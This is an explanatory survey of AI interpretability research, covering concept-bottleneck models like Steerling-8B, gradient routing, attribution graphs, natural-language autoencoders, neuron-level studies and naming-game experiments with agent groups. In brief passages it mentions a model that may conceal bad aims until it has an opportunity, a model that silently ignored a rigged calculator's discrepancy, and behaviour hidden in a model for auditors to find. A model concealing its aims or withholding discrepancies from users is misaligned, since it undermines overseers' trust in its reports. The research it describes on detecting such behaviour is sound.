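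Two designs presented in 2025 aim to make experts easier to interpret. Monet has 262,144 tiny experts in each layer, built by combining a much smaller number of stored pieces. Its developers trained versions with up to 4.1 billion parameters and reported benchmark scores close to those of ordinary models of similar size. When they removed the experts most associated with one subject, accuracy fell mainly in that subject. MoE-X also keeps most neurons inside each expert inactive, and its router favours experts in which few neurons will be active. Its developers report that it predicts text better than GPT-2, a model from 2019, and that its neurons are easier to describe than the features researchers extract from ordinary models with separate tools.

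GPT-2 is a weak standard of comparison, and an expert whose function can be described may still depend on other experts. All the experts read from and write to the same residual channels, and attention passes their outputs to other positions in the text. An expert in layer 20 can therefore depend on anything that an expert in layer 3 wrote. These channels carry thousands of numbers, and the labels on the experts don't explain what information those numbers convey.

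### A layer of named concepts

Another approach is to make the interface between modules readable. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of named concepts from its input and then computes its answer from those concepts. A bird classifier might predict wing colour and beak shape, then use them to choose a species. If the answer depends only on the concepts, a person can see which concepts led to it and correct a wrong one by hand.

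Text is harder because no list of concepts covers everything that a language model needs to know. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues describe an attempt with an 8-billion-parameter model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). Their company, Guide Labs, announced the model in *Steerling-8B* (February 2026). In August, *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) called it the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design.

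Steerling-8B fills in blocks of masked words instead of always predicting the next one. Its concept layer sits between the transformer and the final step that chooses words:

1. The transformer produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers, for each position in the text.
2. One small network computes how active each of 33,732 named concepts is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Another does the same for about 100,000 unnamed concepts, whose content the model settles during training.
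3. Each concept has its own direction, a list of numbers as long as the hidden state. The layer multiplies each direction by the concept's activity and adds up the results.
4. The layer subtracts this total from the hidden state. Whatever remains is the residual.

The score for a possible word y is then an exact sum,

score(y) = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual,

because the final step only multiplies and adds. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute at any position.

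The residual is whatever the concepts leave out, so in normal use the three parts add up to the original hidden state. The layer sorts information into labelled and unlabelled parts without blocking any of it. During training, Madsen and colleagues randomly switched off the residual, which discouraged the model from relying on it. Removing it altogether forced every prediction to go through the concepts, but the model lost enough capability that they kept the residual.

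They report that concepts account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to the model's predictions, a figure that includes unnamed concepts. If named concepts contributed 2 points to a word's score, unnamed ones 5 and the residual 1, the share would be 7/8, or 87.5%, even though only a quarter of the score came from named concepts. Some unnamed concepts can be described. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) lists one for British spelling and one for broken Unicode characters.

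### Leaks within a named concept

A named concept can also carry information that its name doesn't describe. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, the activity of "sports" might also carry information about gender. The sum would still show correctly how much the concept contributed, but the name "sports" would be misleading.

To prevent this, they replaced the model's predicted concepts with the correct labels for part of the training, since a correct label has no room for extra information. They phased this out by the end of training because correct labels aren't available when the model is in use. They also penalised overlap between the named and unnamed parts. The penalty covers only linear relationships, and the measured overlap rose sharply in the last third of the main training run. A further stage of training reduced the overlap by 19%.

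The names fit their concepts fairly well. People who saw only the words most typical of a concept's training passages found a recognisable idea 55% of the time and judged the words incoherent 17% of the time. In a blind comparison of 34 concepts, people rated the fit of automatically generated names at an average of 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written. That study tested the names against the training text. Separately, a language model rated how well each concept's name matches the words the concept promotes in Steerling-8B, giving an average of 3.77 out of 5.

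Even perfect names for the concepts would explain only the model's last step. A person can see that "Mediterranean cuisine" raised the score of a word, but not how the model decided that the concept was present, because the transformer below the concept layer is as hard to interpret as any other. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable.

### The cost of the concept layer

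Madsen and colleagues measured the concept layer's effect on performance by training small models with and without it, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They conclude that the layer has a small, fixed effect on how performance improves with scale. Their four measures of interpretability, which include the accuracy of the concept predictions and the share of each prediction that goes through concepts, all improved as the models grew. This is evidence against the idea that larger models must become harder to interpret, at least for models with this layer.

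The extrapolation to large models is less certain. The list of concepts stayed the same size as the models grew, so the layer made up about 89% of the smallest models' parameters but only 4% of Steerling-8B's. This put the smallest concept models at a disadvantage, which makes their improvement with scale look steeper than it probably is. For models that predict one word at a time, the fitted curves imply that unlimited computing power would bring the loss down to 1.19 with the concept layer and 1.86 without it. Nothing about the layer explains such a large advantage, and the uncertainty is wide, so the curves are a poor guide to performance far beyond the data.

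Guide Labs compared the full-size Steerling-8B with other developers' models, not with a version without the concept layer. It scored within about 10% of the average for models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, and higher than models that had used a similar amount. Those models also differ in their data and design, so the comparison can't isolate the concept layer's effect on performance. Steerling-8B is also weak by current standards, solving only 8.5% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises from 2021.

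### Whether the named concepts work as controls

If the concepts do what their names suggest, changing one should change the output accordingly. Madsen and colleagues tested this by adding a concept's direction to the model's hidden states as it generated text. Before the extra training stage, this expressed the chosen concept somewhat more strongly than prompting for it did (1.07 against 0.91 on a two-point scale), but the text was of much lower quality (0.97 against 1.59). About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added the direction. The model had not been trained with such changes. After some training with them, the concept score rose to 1.25 and the quality score to 1.06.

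An outside test was less encouraging. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave Steerling-8B 400 short descriptions of patients, 144 of whom needed urgent attention, and it recognised 51 of them. They then looked for the 20 concepts most closely associated with each kind of hazard and overrode their activity. These are the results for the 200 cases that a physician had written:

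| Change to the model | Missed hazards it now caught (of 85) | Caught hazards it now missed (of 47) |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off hazard-related concepts | 17 | 25 |
| Switching off random concepts | 26 | 29 |

Both changes worsened the model's hazard detection overall, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Turning the hazard-related concepts up instead gave no net gain at any tested strength.

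The test may have been a poor match for the model. Basu and colleagues describe the concepts as medical, but only about 8% of the library is medical. They also set the concepts' values directly, while Guide Labs' own method changes the hidden states in earlier layers. Still, someone who bought such a model so they could correct its mistakes would probably try something similar. A person can read a concept's name and see its exact contribution to a word, yet be unable to predict how changing it will affect a whole answer.

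### Training a function into a chosen place

Gradient routing, introduced by Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues in 2024, tries to control where a network learns one particular thing, rather than to name everything in the network. The method blocks some weight updates during training, depending on what each example is about. Text about viruses, for instance, might update only a chosen group of neurons. Deleting that group afterwards should remove the knowledge and leave the rest of the model working.

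One of their tests used a network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first half of the list and 5 to 9 to the second half. A new network trained to reconstruct the pictures from the second half alone could reconstruct 5 to 9 but not 0 to 4. This is a stricter check than deleting the first half and testing whether the original network fails on 0 to 4, because the original might fail even if the second half still contained information about those digits in a form it couldn't use.

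Knowledge that seems to be gone can also return after a little retraining. Shilov and colleagues tested for this in 2025 with a later version of the method, on a language model with 254 million parameters. They routed knowledge of biology to a set of weights and then deleted those weights. Restoring that knowledge took seven times as much retraining as it did after a standard method that tries to suppress knowledge in a model that has already been trained.

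These tests are good evidence of where a function is located, but they don't explain how the chosen weights work. The method also requires someone to decide in advance which function to isolate and to label at least some examples of it.

Brain-inspired modular training, which Liu, Gan and Tegmark introduced in 2023, needs no such labels. It gives every neuron a position in space and penalizes longer and stronger connections more heavily, much as brains favour short nerve fibres. The algorithm also swaps neurons' positions when that shortens the wiring. When a small network was trained to compute two unrelated formulas, it visibly split into two unconnected parts. The method works best when the task itself divides neatly, because short wiring can't make interdependent parts of a task independent.

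### What a modular design has to pass

A modular design avoids the trade-off only if people can understand its modules, the interfaces between them carry all the important information, and the system scores as well as an ordinary model that uses the same amount of compute for training and running. If the interfaces leave out some of that information, the design can still look interpretable, because each module has a sensible label even though important computation happens elsewhere.

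| Design | Readable modules | Interfaces carry all that matters | Score at equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mixture of experts | Partly, often by grammar or vocabulary | No, experts share wide, unlabelled channels | Passes, which is why developers use it |
| Monet and MoE-X | Better than ordinary experts | No, for the same reason | Close to ordinary models at small sizes |
| Steerling-8B | Named concepts mostly, the transformer below them no | No, unnamed concepts and the residual also carry information | Small cost in small models, no ordinary twin at full size |
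| Gradient routing | Location known, mechanism not | Passes for chosen functions in small models | Some cost, not measured in large models |
| Brain-inspired modular training | Yes, on toy tasks | Yes, where the task divides | Not tested on large models |

No design meets all three conditions at a useful scale, and the condition on interfaces is the hardest to meet. Guide Labs tested it most directly by removing the residual, and capability fell. This result supports the weak claim that making a model readable reduces its capability, though a longer list of concepts or better training might reduce the loss. It doesn't support the strong claim, because nobody measured whether the model's behaviour also became less complex.

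Strict interfaces between modules could in principle reduce emergent complexity by limiting the interactions that produce it, but they don't necessarily eliminate it. In the cellular automaton Rule 110, each cell exchanges a single readable bit with each neighbour per step, and the row of cells can still carry out any computation. Groups of language agents exchange much richer messages, but people can read those too, as long as the agents communicate only in text.

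## Studies that take apart ordinary trained models

Nearly all the language models people use have dense weights and no built-in labels, so anyone who wants to know how one works has to take it apart after training, which researchers call mechanistic interpretability. They have come closest to a complete explanation with a tiny network that can only add.

### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues described this network in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, where a total that reaches 113 starts again from 0, so 100 + 50 is 37. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised the answers for those pairs, but it began to get the others right only after thousands more rounds of training.

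By then it had developed a method based on trigonometry. It turns each number into an angle, using five different rotation speeds. At speed k, the number a becomes k × a/113 of a full turn, and the network stores the sine and cosine of that angle. To add two angles x and y, it uses identities taught in school, such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

It then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between the answer's angle and the angle of the sum. The score is 1 if the angles match and lower otherwise.

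At speed 14, for example, 100 becomes 1,400/113 turns, or 12 full turns and 44/113 of another. The number 50 lands at 22/113, so the sum is at 66/113. The correct answer, 37, is also at 66/113 and scores 1. But 45 is only 1/113 of a turn away and scores 0.998, which is too close to 1 to separate the two answers reliably. At speed 35, however, 45 is nearly half a turn from the sum and scores −0.99. If all five speeds (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) count equally, 37 gets a total of 5 and 45 gets about 1.4.

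Nanda and colleagues found these waves in the weights and tested whether the network depended on them. Removing the five frequencies ruined its performance, while removing the others slightly improved it. The explanation covers the parts and the mechanism, and it predicts the answer to every possible sum.

Nanda and colleagues showed that the neurons multiplied sines and cosines, but not exactly how. In 2024, Chun Hei Yip and colleagues explained that step in detail for a related network. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that networks with slightly different designs can learn another method for the same sums, so an explanation of one network may not apply to a similar one. The task is also extremely simple, and the researchers knew from the start what it was.

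### More features than neurons

A language model has far more to keep track of than two numbers. Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) how a network can store more features than it has neurons. Suppose that two neurons have to represent three features, and that each feature has its own pattern of activity:

- A is (1, 0).
- B is (−0.5, 0.87).
- C is (−0.5, −0.87).

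To read a feature, one multiplies each neuron's activity by its value in that feature's pattern and adds the results. If only A is present, the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, and setting negative readings to zero gives the correct answer. If A and B are both present, each reads 0.5 instead of 1, so the scheme works well only if the features rarely occur together. Someone looking at the first neuron alone would see it respond to all three features.

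Thousands of neurons can hold a huge number of patterns that barely overlap. Researchers concluded that they would have to separate these patterns before they could read a model, so they used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts the model's activity into a much longer list of features and is trained to reconstruct the original activity from that list. The training penalises both reconstruction errors and having many features active at once. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes an early experiment in which researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, applied this method to a model with 512 neurons. They could make little sense of the neurons, but the features usually had one recognisable meaning each.

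In 2024 Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from a production model, Claude 3 Sonnet. One of them represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model mentioned the bridge constantly when researchers held that feature at a high value. This is good evidence that the feature affects behaviour, but it is less clear that such features are the model's real parts. The experimenters choose how many features to look for, and in the 512-neuron experiment that number ranged from about 2,000 to 100,000. Autoencoders also find features in networks with random weights, and common automated measures of readability often do not distinguish these from the features of trained networks.

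### Tracing one answer through a production model

To explain a model's answer, one needs to know which features caused which, as well as what the features are. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues attempted this for Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs. They trained a substitute for the model's neuron layers, made of 30 million features. For a given prompt, they drew a graph in which each node is an active feature and each edge shows how much one feature contributed to a later one. They then removed the weak nodes and grouped similar ones by hand.

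One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed this route to the answer:

1. The word "Dallas" activates features for Texas.
2. The word "capital" activates features that favour naming a capital city.
3. The two groups together activate features that favour "Austin".

The model also had a weaker, direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin". To check the main route, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and added ones for California. The model then answered "Sacramento", and when they used features for the Byzantine Empire instead, it answered "Constantinople". A model that had only memorised the link between Dallas and Austin wouldn't have responded this way.

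Arora and colleagues later traced the same kind of question through ordinary neurons, without an autoencoder. They found small sets of neurons that mapped a city to its state, and they could change the answer by adjusting those neurons. Two different methods therefore give evidence of the same intermediate step. On a test of subject-verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the outcome.

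Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter. Analyzing even a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of human work.

The substitute model also leaves a lot out. Where its features fail to reproduce the original model's activity, the graph contains "error nodes", which make the totals add up but have no interpretation. In a companion paper on a smaller model, the best substitute predicted the same next word as the original only about half the time when it ran without these corrections. The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved between words but not why the model attended to those words. Each graph explains one answer to one prompt, so a general account of how the model handles geography would require combining a great many of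 them.

### Descriptions in ordinary English

Somebody still has to work out what each feature means. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained language models to describe the activity directly in words. One copy of the model receives the list of numbers from a single layer and writes a few short paragraphs. Another copy estimates the numbers from those paragraphs alone, and training rewards the pair for accurate estimates. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average activity and 1 is perfect, the finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

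The procedure doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even to mean what they appear to mean, so the two copies could have developed a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

False details are a bigger problem. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes were right more often than specific claims, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring words were more likely to be true. The researchers use the descriptions as leads and check them by other means.

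One check used a poem whose first line ends in "grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 usually ends the second line with "rabbit", and the description of its activity at the end of the first line already mentions a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in that description. They then converted both versions back into numbers and added the difference to the model's activity. When the change was strong enough, the rhyme changed about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house". The original description had therefore captured something that influenced the second line before the model wrote any of it.

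In another case, a model used a calculator rigged to return 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for "ends in 91", computed from the original question, outweighed features for "ends in 92" from the tool's output.

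The descriptions also helped researchers find a fault in training. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. References to the other language appeared in the descriptions long before the answer began, often before anything in the prompt suggested it. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They found this cause without tracing the circuit that produced the behaviour.

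### Words the model could produce later

The Jacobian lens is a method for finding information that a model could put into words. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculated one for the path from each layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to its last layer and averaged it over 1,000 prompts. Multiplying a layer's activity by this averaged table gives a ranked list of words that the activity tends to make more likely, now or later in the text.

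In one test, the model had to copy a sentence about an old painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. Neither number appeared in the model's written text.

The J-space is the researchers' name for the part of the activity that a few of these word patterns can account for. It never made up more than 10% of the variance, the total variation in a layer's activity, but it had a disproportionately large influence on the model's answers. The researchers split the patterns for particular concepts into a part inside the J-space, which held 6 to 7% of the variance, and a remainder, which held about 93%. They then tried to change which item the model said it was thinking of by swapping one part or the other. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers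 in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

The J-space is still only part of the mechanism. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, a model with its J-space blocked could still write grammatically and recall simple facts, but it lost its more complex reasoning. In another test, the model continued a passage with an adjective where the grammar required one, but the word "adjective" appeared in the lens only when the question asked for the part of speech. The model must have used that information in both cases. The lens is also largely unreadable in the first third of the layers and represents only concepts that fit into a single token.

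Some of these faults may come from the lens itself. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that discards the noisiest data when computing the average and finds intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably. But even an improved lens would not show activity that a model never turns into words.

### The return to single neurons

Several studies in late 2026 questioned whether researchers had needed to untangle neurons at all. In October, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. The study examined neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, and counted each neuron's positive and negative directions, or poles, separately. It estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain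 unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

Cammarata attributes much of the difference to better tools, and to neurons whose jobs look unrelated but have a common origin. One neuron first detected the letter pair "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that pair. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it responded to an arbitrary mix of things. The 90% estimate is preliminary and depends on how weak a response still counts and how broad "one job" can be.

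In a companion paper on a different Qwen model, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested written descriptions of neurons in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to tell passages that activated the neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time.
- The researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activity with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.
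- They used descriptions to write new text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy because a random passage is unlikely to resemble the neuron's subject, but the other two tests are harder.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, one neuron is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but the neuron makes the word "John" more likely in both cases. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most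 of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

These studies don't rule out superposition. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects it in the residual channels, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons. If that is right, the neurons could be readable even though interpreting the signals between them would still require a lens or an autoencoder.

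### Whether readable neurons make a readable mechanism

Labeling every neuron would still not show which neurons work together or in what order. Jonas and Kording had the same problem with the microprocessor, whose transistors each do a simple job.

Goodfire's researchers and Arora et al. label neurons and also trace the connections between them. The circuit that links a city to its state is a small mechanism that people can understand, but such mechanisms are rare on the scale of a whole model. Nobody has combined the labels into an account of how a large model writes a program or comes to refuse a request.

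The pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that one aim of an early paper in the field was to anticipate harmful behaviour, even in models not yet built. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may fail in the unusual situation that matters most for that purpose, much as the bracket circuit worked on short lists but not on long ones.

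Neurons are already useful for some purposes, even when the full mechanism is unknown. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviour that researchers had hidden in a model.

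### The dispute over where to start

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott say they think it is a mistake to try to rebuild a model's mechanism from its smallest parts. They compare models to the weather, which meteorologists forecast from fronts and pressure systems without following every molecule, and to people, whom psychologists can study without a map of every neuron. They doubt that anybody could compress a model with billions of parameters into an explanation short enough for a person to understand. They recommend starting from high-level patterns. For example, one can find the direction in which a model's activity differs between honest and dishonest statements, then monitor or adjust the model's activity along it.

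They also cite the limited results of bottom-up work. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind spent months studying how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, picks the letter of the right answer in multiple-choice questions. They found a partial explanation that worked less well when they changed the question format. In 2025, another DeepMind team found that features from sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful requests than a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activity, and the team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

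This record is persuasive evidence that taking models apart requires a lot of work, but the argument from compression rules out only a short and complete account of everything in the model. A person investigating a rigged calculator or a sudden switch to Russian needs an account of one behaviour. High-level study also has limits. It can miss the distinctions with no human name that Pierucci and colleagues want to find, and a pattern that reliably accompanies dishonest statements doesn't show how the model came to produce them.

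Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse models, defends the aim of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao's main argument is that several explanations can fit the same behaviour. A model may behave well because training gave it good aims, or because it is concealing bad ones until it has an opportunity. Someone who understands the mechanism could tell which is true, much as a programmer with a debugger can see why a program fails instead of guessing from its output. Gao also expects a true explanation to hold in new situations where a correlation would break down. The argument explains why full understanding would be valuable, but it doesn't show that people can achieve it for a large model, and Gao's evidence of cleaner circuits comes only from small ones.

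Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, has moved to a middle position. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend that researchers choose a problem that matters for safety, find a task where they can measure progress, and try the simplest method first. They would study a model's internals where that helps, but they don't aim for complete reverse engineering. Barez and colleagues list the ambitious and pragmatic approaches among six orientations in current research, so the field hasn't settled on either.

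Much of the 2026 work fits the pragmatic position. Natural-language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens reveal useful information about a model's state, but neither fully explains how the model computes that state. The neuron studies give more support to Gao's view, because they suggest that a model's parts are less entangled than critics supposed.

In practice, studies often combine the two directions. Lindsey and colleagues started from small parts and found a high-level variable, the Texas features. It may also be possible to find good variables automatically, without starting from human concepts. In *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026) trained a network to imitate one with fewer neurons, then searched for the subset of the larger network's neurons that preserved the most information about its patterns of activity. The search used no labels and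 recovered a minimal set corresponding to the neurons of the smaller network. This method is a form of coarse-graining, but it doesn't produce a description in words, and the networks in this test had at most 25 neurons in the layer concerned.

### Laws of training

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, expect to find some of the simplest regularities in the training process rather than in the finished network. In their view, the obstacle to such a theory is complexity rather than opacity, by which they mean only hidden information. Nothing about training is hidden, but its ingredients interact in nonlinear ways. Stein and Raidl were pessimistic for much the same reason.

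Simon and colleagues are more hopeful because physicists have dealt with similar systems by giving up on the detail. They point to signs that this can work for networks too:

- Simplified networks exist whose training mathematicians can solve exactly.
- The equations become easier when one imagines a network of infinite width.
- Short formulas predict how the loss falls with more data and computing power.
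- Engineers can find good training settings on a small model and transfer them to a large one.
- Different networks often develop similar internal representations.

They compare this theory to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect the two to help each other. A successful theory of this kind would predict averages over a whole training run. It could predict a model's loss to several decimal places without predicting whether the model will hide a mistake from its user. It would still show that a process with complicated interactions can be predictable in some respects.

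### Whether larger models are harder to interpret

If complexity came at the expense of interpretability, larger models should be harder to understand. Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. A few studies have compared models of different sizes.

The broadest comparison for language models is by a team writing as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. The team tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each must keep active for a typical token if its loss is to rise by no more than 2.9%. These are the results for the four families of dense models:

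| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed fell with size in every family, for example from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3, so larger models are cleaner by that measure. But the number needed rose, because larger models have many more neurons. At one minute per neuron, examining the 286,000 neurons for a single token would take a person more than two years of full-time work.

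The number of neurons to explain grew more slowly than the number of parameters. The comparison may also be slightly unfair to large models, because they start with a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise is a smaller absolute increase. Explaining one behaviour takes far fewer neurons (100 for verb agreement) than preserving a model's predictions on all kinds of text, but nobody has measured how that smaller number changes with model size.

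The team also cautioned that neurons in mixture-of-experts models, the design Tigges and colleagues studied, look selective partly because the router sends each expert only certain tokens. In two such models, grouping the tokens by a standard statistical method made the neurons look almost as selective. The team hasn't yet run this check on the model Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

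Research on image models has produced conflicting results. Cammarata trained versions of one network over a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. The smaller versions had coarser concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for different cars. In an earlier study, *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Roland Zimmermann and colleagues asked people to judge which images would activate particular neurons in nine vision models. They found no benefit from larger models or more data, and some modern designs were less readable than an old one. Cammarata changed the network's architecture as well as its size, and believes that architecture was the main reason earlier networks were hard to read. If so, design matters more than size, and the two findings are compatible.

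The newer tools provide only tentative evidence about the effect of model size. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude models of different sizes to hold a concept in mind during another task, and the Jacobian lens tended to detect the concept more often in larger models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recovered a smaller share of the activity of Opus 4.6 than of two Haiku models, but the descriptions for Opus 4.6 did best on four of five tests of informativeness. They warn against treating this as a comparison of model sizes because the three systems had different amounts of training.

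Size is also only a stand-in for complexity. In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025) kept network size fixed and varied the difficulty of the task. They trained small networks to tell apart two kinds of image that either looked very different or, like handwritten 7s and 9s, looked alike. They then replaced every weight with +1 or −1 according to its sign, which gives a very crude description of the network. The simplified network still worked fairly well on the easy task but did no better than guessing on the hard one.

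That result is weaker evidence than it seems that harder tasks need more detailed descriptions, because a crude description of the network for the hard task also existed. Finding it depended on knowing which weights to leave out. When the researchers deleted the smallest weights before simplifying the rest, the network's performance recovered abruptly. With the right number of weights deleted, it even beat the original network with the same weights deleted and the rest left at full precision.

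## Controlled experiments with groups of agents that write to each other

Najarro and colleagues argue that groups of language agents can be both complex and readable, a combination they call "conversable complexity". Such a group ought to be harder to understand than a single model, because the models affect each other as well as being complicated inside. Agents lack the simplicity that makes a cell in a cellular automaton readable, but people can question them, and they leave a written record of what they did.

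Agents in such a group have been compared to the cells of an animal. Each cell is very complicated, but a biologist who studies the whole animal can ignore most of that complexity and look at how the cells interact. Agents interact in ordinary language, so a researcher can follow their exchanges without first decoding them. The researcher can also open an agent's memory file, change a sentence, and run the group again to see what difference it makes.

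### Six ways to study an agent

Najarro and colleagues list six "channels" through which people can interpret an agent:

- Behavioural: give the agent many inputs and look for patterns in what it does.
- Attributional: find out which parts of the input, or which components of the model, were responsible for an output.
- Concept-based: look for internal patterns that stand for single concepts, for example with a sparse autoencoder.
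- Mechanistic: trace the circuit that carries out a computation.
- Agentic: read the reasoning that the agent writes as it works, and ask it afterwards why it acted or declined to act.
- Stigmergic: read the traces that agents leave in their surroundings, such as shared files, tool calls and finished documents.

The agentic and stigmergic channels are additions to an existing list. Biologists use the word "stigmergy" for coordination through traces, as when ants follow a scent that other ants left. In a 2023 simulation of a small town, researchers used the agents' stored memories to reconstruct how news had spread and how the agents had come to know each other. They didn't need to look inside the model to do this.

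### How a group settles on a name

The best-controlled evidence on agent groups comes from the naming game, which researchers have long used to study how people come to share a word. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran it with 24 copies of a language model. At each step, the program picks two agents at random, and each chooses a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. Both agents gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't.

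Each agent sees a record of its last five interactions, with both players' choices and the points it earned. The prompt doesn't mention a larger group, so the agents have a reason to match their current partner but no reason to seek general agreement. The program also shuffles the list of letters every time, so that no letter has the advantage of always coming first.

At first the agents rarely match. Several letters are about equally popular for a while, then one quickly takes over. With three of the four models Ashery and colleagues tested, the whole group was using the same letter by about round 15. Llama 2, the least advanced model, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups that could choose from the whole alphabet.

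### A bias that no single agent had

Some letters won much more often than others, even with models that showed no preference among letters when they had no memory of earlier play.

To find out why, Ashery and colleagues reduced the list to two letters, Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent with an empty memory chose M 50.8% of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss in 10,000 trials. After one interaction, it nearly always kept its letter if the letters had matched and switched to its partner's letter if they hadn't. This still treated the two letters about equally. The difference appeared at the third interaction:

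| First interaction | Second interaction | Chance of choosing M next |
|---|---|---|
| Played M, partner played Q | Played Q, partner played M | 84.8% |
| Played Q, partner played M | Played M, partner played Q | 54.9% |

These two histories are identical except that the letters are swapped. If the agent treated the letters alike, its chance of choosing M in the second case would be 100 − 84.8 = 15.2%. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, the chance of choosing M was 56.3%. Agents therefore encountered M more often, matched on it more often, and kept using it, until the group settled on M.

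The strength of the effect varied. With a Llama 3 model, M won all 40 games against Q, but F beat J in only 24 of 40, a split that chance could easily produce. The bias also appeared when the researchers reworded the prompt or replaced the letters with random strings.

Testing one agent with an empty memory could not have revealed this bias, but the researchers explained it without looking inside the model. With two letters, each remembered interaction has four possible outcomes, so there are only 4^5 = 1,024 possible full memories of five interactions. For this game, a model with 70 billion parameters reduces to a table that gives the chance of choosing M for each memory.

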